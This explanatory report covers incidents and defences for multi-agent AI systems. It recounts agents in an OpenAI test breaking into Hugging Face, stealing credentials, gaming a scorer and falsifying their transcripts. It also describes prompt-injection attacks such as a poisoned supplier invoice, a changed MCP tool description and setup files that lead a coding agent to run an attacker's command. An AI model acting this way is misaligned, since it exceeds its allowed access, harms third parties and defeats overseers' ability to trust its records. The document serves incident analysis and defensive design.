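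These exchanges are weak evidence of how well pressure works on agents. Several of the recruits had already concluded that they would fail, so they had little to lose by agreeing. Wijk and colleagues also don't report how many agents refused. Unlike the experiments on trust between agents, the incident had no comparison group.

### How OpenAI learned it was responsible

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have, and more warnings followed.

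| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the research network. Responders linked this to ExploitGym and to a message board on the package service. | On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic took the package service offline. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and restarted the tests on 7 July. |
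| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in. | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual requests by accounts belonging to the package service. | Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had left on an outside service contained Hugging Face credentials. | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. |

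Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account in its evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. The exchange took place nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

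More logging wouldn't have fixed the 27 June failure. Responders had correctly identified the message board and the test behind it, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp its significance when they rebuilt the service in July. The model behind the agents in the restarted tests had also undergone part of its training while the earlier board was in use, which OpenAI thinks made the idea of a message board more likely to recur. An investigator would not have found that cause even in perfect logs of the July tests. The oldest confirmed file that agents wrote to the service dates from 20 April, 90 days before the alert that exposed them.

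### Rebuilding the attack from outside

Hugging Face had to work out what happened without access to the agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system running an unknown model across many short-lived sandboxes. The company used language models to sort more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

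Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The company rebuilt these actions from logs that the agents had left on a third party's sandbox, which they had broken into and used as a base. It would have had much less evidence if the attackers had hidden their activity better.

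Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the total is a poor measure of the damage. Investigators also need to know each action's parameters. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that whenever an agent made a destructive request to a cloud service, it set an option that only simulates the action. If the logs had recorded the names of the requests but not their parameters, an investigator would have counted deletions that never happened.

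Other evidence was in open Hugging Face repositories, where the agents had stored working files and an outside monitoring team happened to be cataloguing new uploads. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the team retrieved 510 of 544 files, including attack tools and command results. The retrieved files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Reconstructing the full attack required records from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the third-party sandbox and the outside storage service, and no one held all of them when the investigation began.

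### Tracing 1,200 agents

Wijk and colleagues had far better access, but their understanding of the incident still changed as they received more data. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end of the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators learned only then that agents had altered some of the records and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

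To test whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the probable author, but not the action, for another six. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 doesn't quite support that wording, since 99 matches out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 95%. They also estimated that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity, but the plausible range is roughly 86 to 97%.

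Some activity is missing from the main record because sandboxes reset. Agents also communicated through channels that record doesn't include. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened.

The agents had trouble identifying one another as well. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and 429 signed messages had appeared on the board. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but nothing tied the key to a particular run at OpenAI. In at least one case, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

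### Altered transcripts

The agents' false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts also damaged the evidence, because it led them to develop ways to falsify those transcripts. The first methods added fake text to a command's real output. Later ones replaced the output completely or ran a different command from the one in the transcript. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

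Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All of these cases were small, obvious tests. A careful forgery would be harder to find, and the investigators can't rule out having missed some. Their first search for deception missed even the obvious cases. Many agents also tried to change earlier entries, but the investigators found no attempt that succeeded.

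In their written reasoning, the agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found very little about deceiving people. But a false entry misleads a human reader just as well, so an investigator can't trust the entries just because the agents were targeting the scorer.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict this part of the investigation. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. Wijk and colleagues, however, found false output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but neither report establishes whether they do.

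### Using a model to investigate models

Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, so people couldn't have read all this material in six days. Wijk and colleagues instead used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as tampering or warning a human, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to accept much of the rest without checking it.

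The investigators report that their analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but doubt they would have noticed.

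OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, based partly on how the analysis agents labeled 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When they had to choose one main motive, they picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Nobody checked these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, so the accounts differ less than they first appear to.

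Limited access also constrained the investigation. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so they couldn't replay events with it. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they considered the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again when making judgement calls, but that they stand by their conclusions.

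### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Finding out which message caused a failure is harder than finding out who wrote it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of failed task records from 127 multi-agent systems. In each record, human annotators marked the decisive error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

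Language models then tried to find the same step. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Models were better at finding the agent when given the whole record at once, and better at finding the error when they went through it step by step.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by having the model consider what would have happened if a given step had been different. On automatically generated systems, it found the right step 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the baseline. On systems designed by people, which tend to have longer records, the figures were 29.3% and 12.1%. It still chose the wrong step more than half the time on both. These results come from 2025 models, and stronger ones may well do better.

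Who&When assumes that some agent made a decisive error, and a stronger model wouldn't fix the problem with that assumption. In the case of the thief's invoice, all three agents did their jobs correctly. A method that must name an agent would blame one of them anyway, perhaps the payment agent because it acted last. The fault lay in the email and in the company's failure to keep a trusted list of accounts, not in any agent's step.

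### Linked traces

Engineers already have a way to join the logs of separate programs. When a task starts, the software gives it a trace identifier, which every later request carries with it. Each operation also gets its own identifier and records that of the operation that started it. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, has defined a common format for passing these identifiers along, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project, provides tools for recording them. A trace of the fraudulent payment might look like this:

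```
trace 7f3a   pay outstanding invoices
  1  planner: ask for new invoices
     2  reader: open_mail, email 88213
  3  planner: find_order, approved order returned
  4  planner: order payment
     5  payment agent: pay, account ...8852, EUR 2340.00
```

The trace shows that operation 4 led to operation 5, even if many other payments took place in the same second. But it doesn't show that the account number in operation 4 came from the email in operation 2. To show that, the log must include the contents of the messages or a label that follows each value from its source.

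A trace also covers only the communication routes that engineers set it up to record. If agents communicate through folder names in a package cache, their messages have no identifier. Wijk and colleagues had to search whole transcripts to match the messages on the board to their authors. Shared memory creates a similar gap unless each note includes the identifier of the task that saved it.

### Tamper-evident logs

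A trace is no use if someone can rewrite it afterwards. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from its own contents and from the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the *i*-th entry, hᵢ is its code and ‖ joins two pieces of data. H is a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed-length code so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Changing the account number in the fifth of eight entries would change the fifth code and every code after it.

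This works only if someone else holds a copy of the latest code, because an intruder who controls the whole log could change the fifth entry and recalculate the codes from that entry on. The company might therefore send the latest code to an outside service every minute, so that an intruder could alter only the entries made since the last copy without being detected.

The method proves that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If an agent falsifies a command's output before it reaches the log, as the agents did in July, the log will contain the false version. Signatures have the same weakness, since they only identify the key that signed a record.

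A second record kept elsewhere offers better protection. If the machine that runs a command keeps its own log where the agent can't reach it, an investigator can compare that log with the transcript. In the accounts-payable system, the investigator can check the payment against the bank's record and the reader's transcript against the mail server's copy of the email.

### The privacy cost

The most useful logs are also the most dangerous to keep. A full record of the planner's context would contain suppliers' bank details, prices, employees' emails and perhaps passwords pasted into messages. It would combine data that the company normally keeps in separate systems, and engineers and outside investigators could read all of it. For this reason, OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems have left prompts and outputs out of the log unless a developer opts in. A company that accepts this default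 protects its suppliers' data but may lose the text that explains a bad payment.

European data protection law requires companies to erase personal data they no longer need, but removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its chain of hashes. A company can instead store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. A plain hash of an account number isn't safe, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company deletes that value along with the text.

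### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

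These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

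A hiring agent would probably fall under the earlier date. The accounts-payable system probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the list. Even where the duties apply, the Act doesn't specifically require a company to keep the messages between agents or the contents of a context window. It also limits each company's duty to logs under its own control, so an investigator who needs the login history of Halden Paper's mailbox would have to ask the email provider.

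## What identity controls settle and what they leave open

Good identity controls, such as logins, access tokens and roles, let an investigator reliably establish which agent made a payment and who gave it the authority to do so. They also limit what a misled agent can do and let the company shut out one agent without stopping the others. They can't reveal that the account on a supplier's invoice belongs to a thief, because they check the caller and its permissions, which the thief hasn't changed.

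A company can go further and tie a token to a single payment, with a fixed account and amount, so that no agent can change them afterwards. The payment can still go to the wrong account if the account number came from an unreliable source.

### Valid tokens, wrong payee

Suppose the accounts-payable company adopts every common identity control. Each agent authenticates, or proves which program it is, usually with a cryptographic key. Administrators give each agent a role, a named set of permissions. The login service issues tokens that expire within minutes. Each token names the person the agent is working for, an arrangement called delegated access. The agents sign their messages to one another, so a recipient can tell which key holder sent a message and whether anyone has changed it.

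The thief's version of invoice 4471 then arrives, and the payment agent calls `pay`.

| Control | Question it answers | Answer for the thief's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Which program is calling? | The company's payment agent |
| Role | May this agent make payments? | Yes, up to €10,000 |
| Short-lived token | Is the permission still current? | Yes, the token is 20 seconds old |
| Delegated access | For whom is the agent acting? | The accounts clerk who started the run |
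| Signed message | Did the planner send this order, unaltered? | Yes |

Every answer is correct, but €2,340 still goes to the account ending in 8852. The planner did send the order, and its signature protects the thief's account number from alteration in transit. Checking the email's sender wouldn't help either, because the thief wrote from Halden Paper's real mailbox.

### How agents pass on authority

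So far, each agent in the example has had its own standing token. A company can instead start each run with a person's authority and delegate parts of it to the agents.

Most web services do this with OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on somebody's behalf without knowing that person's password. MCP relies on it too. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades one token for another.

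In the accounts-payable system, a clerk would log in and start the run. The planner would receive a token that represents the clerk and is addressed to the payment agent, so the bank would reject it. The planner would pass this token along with its order. The payment agent would then send it to the login service, together with a token that identifies the payment agent itself, and name the bank as the service it wants to call. After checking both tokens against its own rules, the login service would issue a new one with contents like these:

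```
addressed to   the bank's payment service
on behalf of   accounts clerk
permission     pay
expires in     60 seconds
actor          payment agent
   earlier actor   planner
```

This is delegation, because the bank can see both the clerk and the agent acting for the clerk. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk and the bank can't tell the agent from the clerk. This happens if the payment agent sends only the clerk's token, so adopting token exchange doesn't automatically give a company clear records.

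Permissions don't narrow automatically either. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting each token's scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, but they let the login service decide what to grant. A token may also name the party allowed to act for its subject. If the planner's token names the payment agent, the login service can refuse to let the reader agent exchange it.

Revoking the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents have obtained with it. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old and new tokens. If the company revoked the clerk's token at 10:00:00, a 60-second payment token issued ten seconds earlier would still work until 10:00:50, unless the company had built its own way to cancel it too. Short lifetimes are therefore the main safeguard against leftover authority, but one of the standard's examples uses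 a token that lasts an hour, and even a minute is enough time for an agent to make a payment.

### Authority narrows while influence spreads

With proper delegation, each agent receives only the part of its delegator's authority that it needs. But more people can influence each successive agent, because every message can carry text from earlier in the chain.

| Agent | What its token allows | Whose text can reach it |
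|---|---|---|
| Reader | Reading the invoice mailbox | Anyone who can email the company |
| Planner | Using the ledger and shared memory, requesting payments | The clerk, and everyone who can reach the reader |
| Payment agent | Paying up to €10,000 | Everyone who can reach the planner |

The planner gives the reader a small part of its authority, so a thief who stole the reader's token could read invoices but couldn't pay anyone. However, the reader's report determines how the planner uses the rest of that authority. A thief can therefore get money out of the bank without any token by sending the reader an email.

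The delegation history in the payment token doesn't show this route. It lists the planner, which passed on the authority to pay, but not the reader or the author of the email, because they never held that authority. Even if a fuller history included an untrusted agent, a bank that followed the standard couldn't refuse the payment for that reason. The standard requires a service that receives a token to base its access decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only".

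Applying David C's rule of thumb about lowering a model's privileges requires a record of where information came from, which tokens of this kind don't carry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists access delegation and the tracking of prompts and data sources as separate areas of work.

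### A bypassed review and an executed action

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the agent that approves an action fails. In their chain of four agents, a Supervisor passed each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieved information, a Validator approved or refused the task, and an Executor carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Supervisor was ordinary software, and the agents that used a language model all ran the same 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

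The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them with three random seeds, giving each condition 108 safe trials and 72 unsafe ones. When the defences were on, the Executor required a signed token valid for one task and one use, and checked with a separate policy program that the action was allowed, before it touched the database. The policy program never read the retrieved documents, so their contents could not change which actions it allowed.

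They tried two attacks. In one, which they call memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and forged its approvals. The routine could also hold the secret key for signing tokens. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false statement that somebody had already approved the task, and the real Validator had to judge the resulting summary.

Safin and colleagues counted bypassed reviews separately from executed actions. Their Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of unsafe tasks for which the attack displaced the Validator's review, and their Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

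| Attack | Defences | Reviews bypassed | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | Token and policy check | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token and policy check | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token, policy check and Observer | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

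The researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything, so the 100% bypass rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker could fool a Validator. The test did show that a completely compromised Validator led to no unsafe actions when the Executor made its own checks.

To find out which check was responsible, the researchers repeated the first attack with each one switched off in turn, against an attacker who held the signing key. The policy check alone blocked every unsafe action, while the signed token alone gave the same result as no defence. The attacker could sign a valid token for anything, so the signature proved only that someone with the key had made it. Safin and colleagues conclude that a signature does not establish permission to act.

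The researchers ran this comparison with a single seed and only against an attacker who had the key, the case where signatures help least. Signed tokens may well stop an attacker without the key, but they didn't test this. A real system could also keep the key in a signing service, out of the Validator's reach, although a misled Validator could still request a token from that service.

The first test was easy to pass because the policy check's rules copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a handwritten list of which actions were allowed on which resources, and again no unsafe action got through. That list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, but the same group had written both. The results are good evidence that a separate program can enforce a policy that a misled agent can't override, but they don't show how often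 a company would write the right policy.

The second attack failed even without defences. The forged approval was so blatant that the Validator treated it as suspicious and also refused about half of the safe tasks. The attack would therefore have worked for someone who only wanted to disrupt the work. The difference between the refusal rates of 59.3% and 49.1% probably means little, because neither the token nor the policy check could influence the Validator, and the rate varied considerably between seeds.

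The Observer in the last row was an extra model call that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read the summary. It cut refusals of safe tasks from 53 to 8 out of 108. The Validator also approved three unsafe tasks out of 72, up from none, but the Executor's checks stopped all three. Safin and colleagues warn that a subtler forgery could be harder to detect, and note that they tested only one model and one design.

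Their handwritten policy would not have stopped the thief's payment, because it received only the proposed action and the resources involved, and the payment agent's job is to pay suppliers from the company's account.

### The case for identity controls

An agent without permission to pay can't pay, however thoroughly an attacker misleads it. Defences that rely on the model's judgement can't guarantee this. If the payment agent's limit is €10,000, the thief's invoice can't cost the company €100,000 in one payment. A role check also needs no list of attacks and works just as well when attackers change their wording.

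A theft in August 2025 shows the risk of broad permissions. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, describes how attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The attackers didn't need to mislead the agent, because its tokens already gave wide access that companies rarely reviewed. Kovalsky works for Netskope, which sells security products, but the reasoning is sound, because narrow tokens with short lifetimes would have exposed less data for less time. A company can also bind a token to a key held by the agent, so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

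The same principle protects data inside a company. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend filtering records by the user's permissions before they reach the model's context window. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), they say an agent shouldn't be able to retrieve a record that its user couldn't open in the normal application. This filtering would have blocked the customer who asked Unit 42's investment assistant for someone else's transaction. It wouldn't have stopped the attack in *OMNI-LEAK*, because the user who asked the harmless question was authorised to see the private table.

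Separate identities also let a company shut off one agent without disabling the others. If all three agents in the accounts-payable system used the same credential, revoking it would stop the company from reading its invoices as well as paying them. Even with separate identities, many companies may not be ready to act quickly. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a survey by Kiteworks, another security vendor, in which 60% of organisations said they couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

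Attribution may be the most underrated benefit of identity controls. When an agent uses an employee's login, a log can't show which of them acted, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out. Giving the agent its own identity settles that question. The login service also keeps its own record of each token. Some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tampered with their transcripts, but doing so can't falsify that record. Kaplan (2025), in *The Emerging Identity Imperatives of Agentic AI*, goes further, proposing separate identities for the orchestrator, the model and each tool connector within an agent. That would help an investigator locate a fault, although Kaplan, too, works for a company that sells such identities.

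Accurate attribution can still mislead people about whether an action was legitimate. Six national cyber agencies, including those of the US, the UK and Australia, published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. In a scenario from the guidance, quoted by Zuplo, an attacker misuses an agent with too many permissions, and "the system produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection." The log of the thief's payment would look legitimate in the same way.

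### Tying a token to one payment

An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as "pay". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, define a way to request something much more specific. Their main example is a bank transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant at a given account. For Halden Paper's genuine invoice, the request might contain:

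```
type      payment
amount    EUR 2340.00
payee     Halden Paper
account   ...0417
memo      Invoice 4471
```

The login service shows these details to the clerk and, once the clerk approves them, attaches them to the token. When the payment agent calls `pay`, the bank compares the call with the token and refuses any other account or amount. Even if someone misleads the payment agent after the approval, the agent has no authority to pay anyone else. Fixing the memo also stops the planner from using it to send out other suppliers' prices, provided the bank also compares the memo with the token.

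Even with exact details, the agent could pay the same invoice again before the token expires, unless the bank also limits it to one use.

But if the planner takes the details from the thief's invoice, the token will authorise a payment of exactly €2,340 to the thief's account. The clerk's approval adds little, because the invoice shows the same account number. The token then protects that number from alteration, as the planner's signature did.

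A better solution uses another feature of the standard, which lets the login service add details that the requesting program left out. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program asks for access to bank accounts without naming any, and the user then selects them. The accounts-payable company could apply this to supplier accounts. The planner would request a payment of €2,340 to Halden Paper and leave the account blank, and the login service would fill it in from a list of separately confirmed accounts. The account number in the email would then never reach the bank. An attacker could still persuade the planner to pay a different supplier on the list.

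This takes more work than an ordinary permission because somebody has to define the fields for each type of request, and the bank has to check them. The standard also provides no general method for deciding whether one request exceeds another. For example, only rules written for that type of payment can determine whether an approval to pay Halden Paper €2,340 once also allows paying it €1,170 twice.

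### When an identity check becomes a runtime control

A role check needs only the caller's identity and the name of the tool, so an administrator can decide who may use the tool before any invoice arrives. A bank that checks an account number against the approved values in a token has to read the actual call each time. This check is therefore a runtime control, even though the token comes from the login service.

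By this test, the €10,000 limit was already more than an identity control, because the bank must read the amount to apply it. Safin and colleagues' policy program is a borderline case because it checked every action as it happened, but only for the kind of action and the resources involved, much as a role check does.

Some security engineers might object that this draws the boundary of identity controls too tightly. Access systems have long been able to take account of conditions such as the time of day or the sensitivity of a file, and an account number could be treated as another condition. Booth and colleagues include one such system among their candidate standards for agents. The objection is reasonable as a point about terminology, but whatever the check is called, it needs information that a login service doesn't normally hold. A login service usually has data about employees, programs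 and permissions. To stop the thief, it also needs Halden Paper's bank account details, and the company has to keep them accurate.

When a company buys a product or reads a claim that identity controls have solved the confused deputy problem, it should ask whether the product compares the values in each call with an independent record. It should also ask who keeps that record accurate.

### Where the standards stand

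NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) are both working on agent identity. Token exchange and rich authorisation requests are already on the IETF's standards track, but neither was written specifically for AI agents, and developers use them in different ways.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards don't define a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom, so software from different companies may misread each other's tokens. It proposes separate, fixed fields for the registered program, the person who gave the authority and the agent that is using it. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) addresses a gap in RFC 9396, which gives programs no standard way to discover which details a service requires. Developers currently have to arrange this privately. Both documents are individual proposals, and the April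 version of McGuinness's was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

NIST's work began in February 2026 with a concept paper that consists largely of questions. In it, Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses. The project's first phase covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore cover the company's planner but probably not a supplier's agent that contacts the planner over A2A.

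In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for building on existing identity systems. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, Fisher warns against sharing a user's credentials with an agent and against relying too much on human approval, since people who see constant requests start to accept them without reading. The post suggests instead setting limits on the agent's actions in an approved "flight plan" before it starts. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

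*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should be involved when the stakes are high, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, the separation that worked in Safin and colleagues' experiment.

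NIST calls for combining delegation, minimal permissions, separate policies and predictable access decisions to prevent confused deputy attacks, and doesn't expect any single principle to be enough. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. NIST plans to test the principles in demonstrations for businesses and consumers, then publish a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

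## What build and release checks settle and what they leave open

With build and release checks, a company can establish which software it is running, whether anyone altered that software on the way, and whether it contains flaws that engineers know how to find. These checks are enough to prevent several attacks on the accounts-payable system, including SQL hidden in a supplier's name. None of them stops the thief's invoice, because it arrives after release and the software handles it as designed.

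The agents' shared memory, their tools and the models behind them can also change after release. A company can freeze some of these and compare them with the approved version before use, but it can't control what its suppliers write in their emails. Some build pipelines contain agents too, and outsiders have misled those agents just by filing a bug report.

### What each check establishes

Suppose the company runs all the usual checks before it releases its three agents.

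| Check | What it can establish | An attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanning | The code has none of the dangerous patterns the scanner looks for | SQL in a supplier's name |
| Dependency list | Which outside components the release contains, and which versions | Attacks on a component with a published flaw, once someone replaces it |
| Signed package | Who published the package, and that nobody has changed it since | A doctored copy on a download site |
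| Pinned version | Every installation uses the same version | A malicious update that installs itself |
| Automated tests | The agents behave as expected on the chosen inputs | A known attack that a later change lets back in |
| Red-team exercise | What skilled testers could break in the time they had | The attacks they found, once developers fix them |

A code scanner can find the line that pastes a supplier's name into a query without knowing what name an attacker will send, but it can't examine code that arrives after the scan. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a software project contained no malicious code. The project's setup instructions led a coding agent to run a script that fetched a command from the attacker's DNS records and executed it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's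 machine.

A dependency list is most useful when somebody announces a flaw. A company with an up-to-date list could have quickly checked whether its version of `mcp-server-git` predated the fix for injected options. Signatures identify the publisher but don't show that the contents are safe. If an intruder gets into a supplier's build system, the supplier may sign the intruder's code. Pinning blocks unreviewed updates, but it also blocks security fixes until someone changes the pin.

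### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose the company gives its agents 1,000 test tasks and no task fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%.

At 20,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% still means 60 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need about 60,000 tests without a failure, and it would have to start again after any change that might affect the agents' behaviour.

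Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If the 720 failed injection attempts in the Trajectory Labs test were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4%.

The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble the tests, and an attacker can make sure that they don't. A sentence that fools the planner every time might appear in only one ordinary invoice in a million. A test of 1,000 ordinary invoices would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovered it would succeed on every attempt. Attackers can also repeat a less reliable attack, and one that works 0.3% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 emails.

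Red teams search for such sentences deliberately, so their exercises suit this problem better than random tests. But an unsuccessful search doesn't give a comparable bound, because the testers' attempts aren't a random sample of what attackers will try.

### What a company can freeze

Developers can test samples of the text that agents will read and limit its sources, but the accounts-payable system has to accept invoices from outside.

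A company can freeze part of the agents' memory. For example, it could release the system with a reviewed, read-only list of supplier accounts and treat every change to the list as a new release. It can't freeze the planner's own notes this way, because they record what happens after release. Hashing the notes wouldn't expose the thief's account number either, because the note containing it was wrong from the start.

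Agents may also discover new tools and other agents while they run. The company can replace open discovery with a fixed list of approved services, but it loses some of A2A's flexibility. An approved service can still change while keeping the same name. Unit 42 warns that a trusted agent can turn malicious by updating its agent card or its internal logic. Signed cards keep out impostors but don't stop someone from subverting the real agent.

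The public MCP registry doesn't help much either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers all 21,643 servers that the registry held in August 2026 and reports that none of their 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. To find out what a tool's description was last month, a company needs to have saved its own copy.

### A tool that changed after approval

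Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker can use such a change. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description was harmless when the user first approved it.

The next time the server started, it supplied a different description, which contained instructions to redirect any WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. The agent, running in the Cursor code editor, followed them. It did not need to call the fact tool, because the description was already in its context window.

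Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", with the chat history out of view to the right. Isolating the attacker's server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped, since the attack needed only the description. Some applications showed users the original description but didn't tell them when it changed. Nearly a year later, *MCP-38* (2026) still described this as the behaviour of current MCP clients.

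### Pinning a tool's description

A client can extend a build-time check to cover this attack. When someone approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its name, description and schema. Whenever the server lists its tools again, the client recalculates the hash and, if it has changed, blocks the tool until someone approves the new definition. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends this and notes that package managers already pin installed software in the same way. *ETDI* (2025) proposes strengthening the tool definitions themselves.

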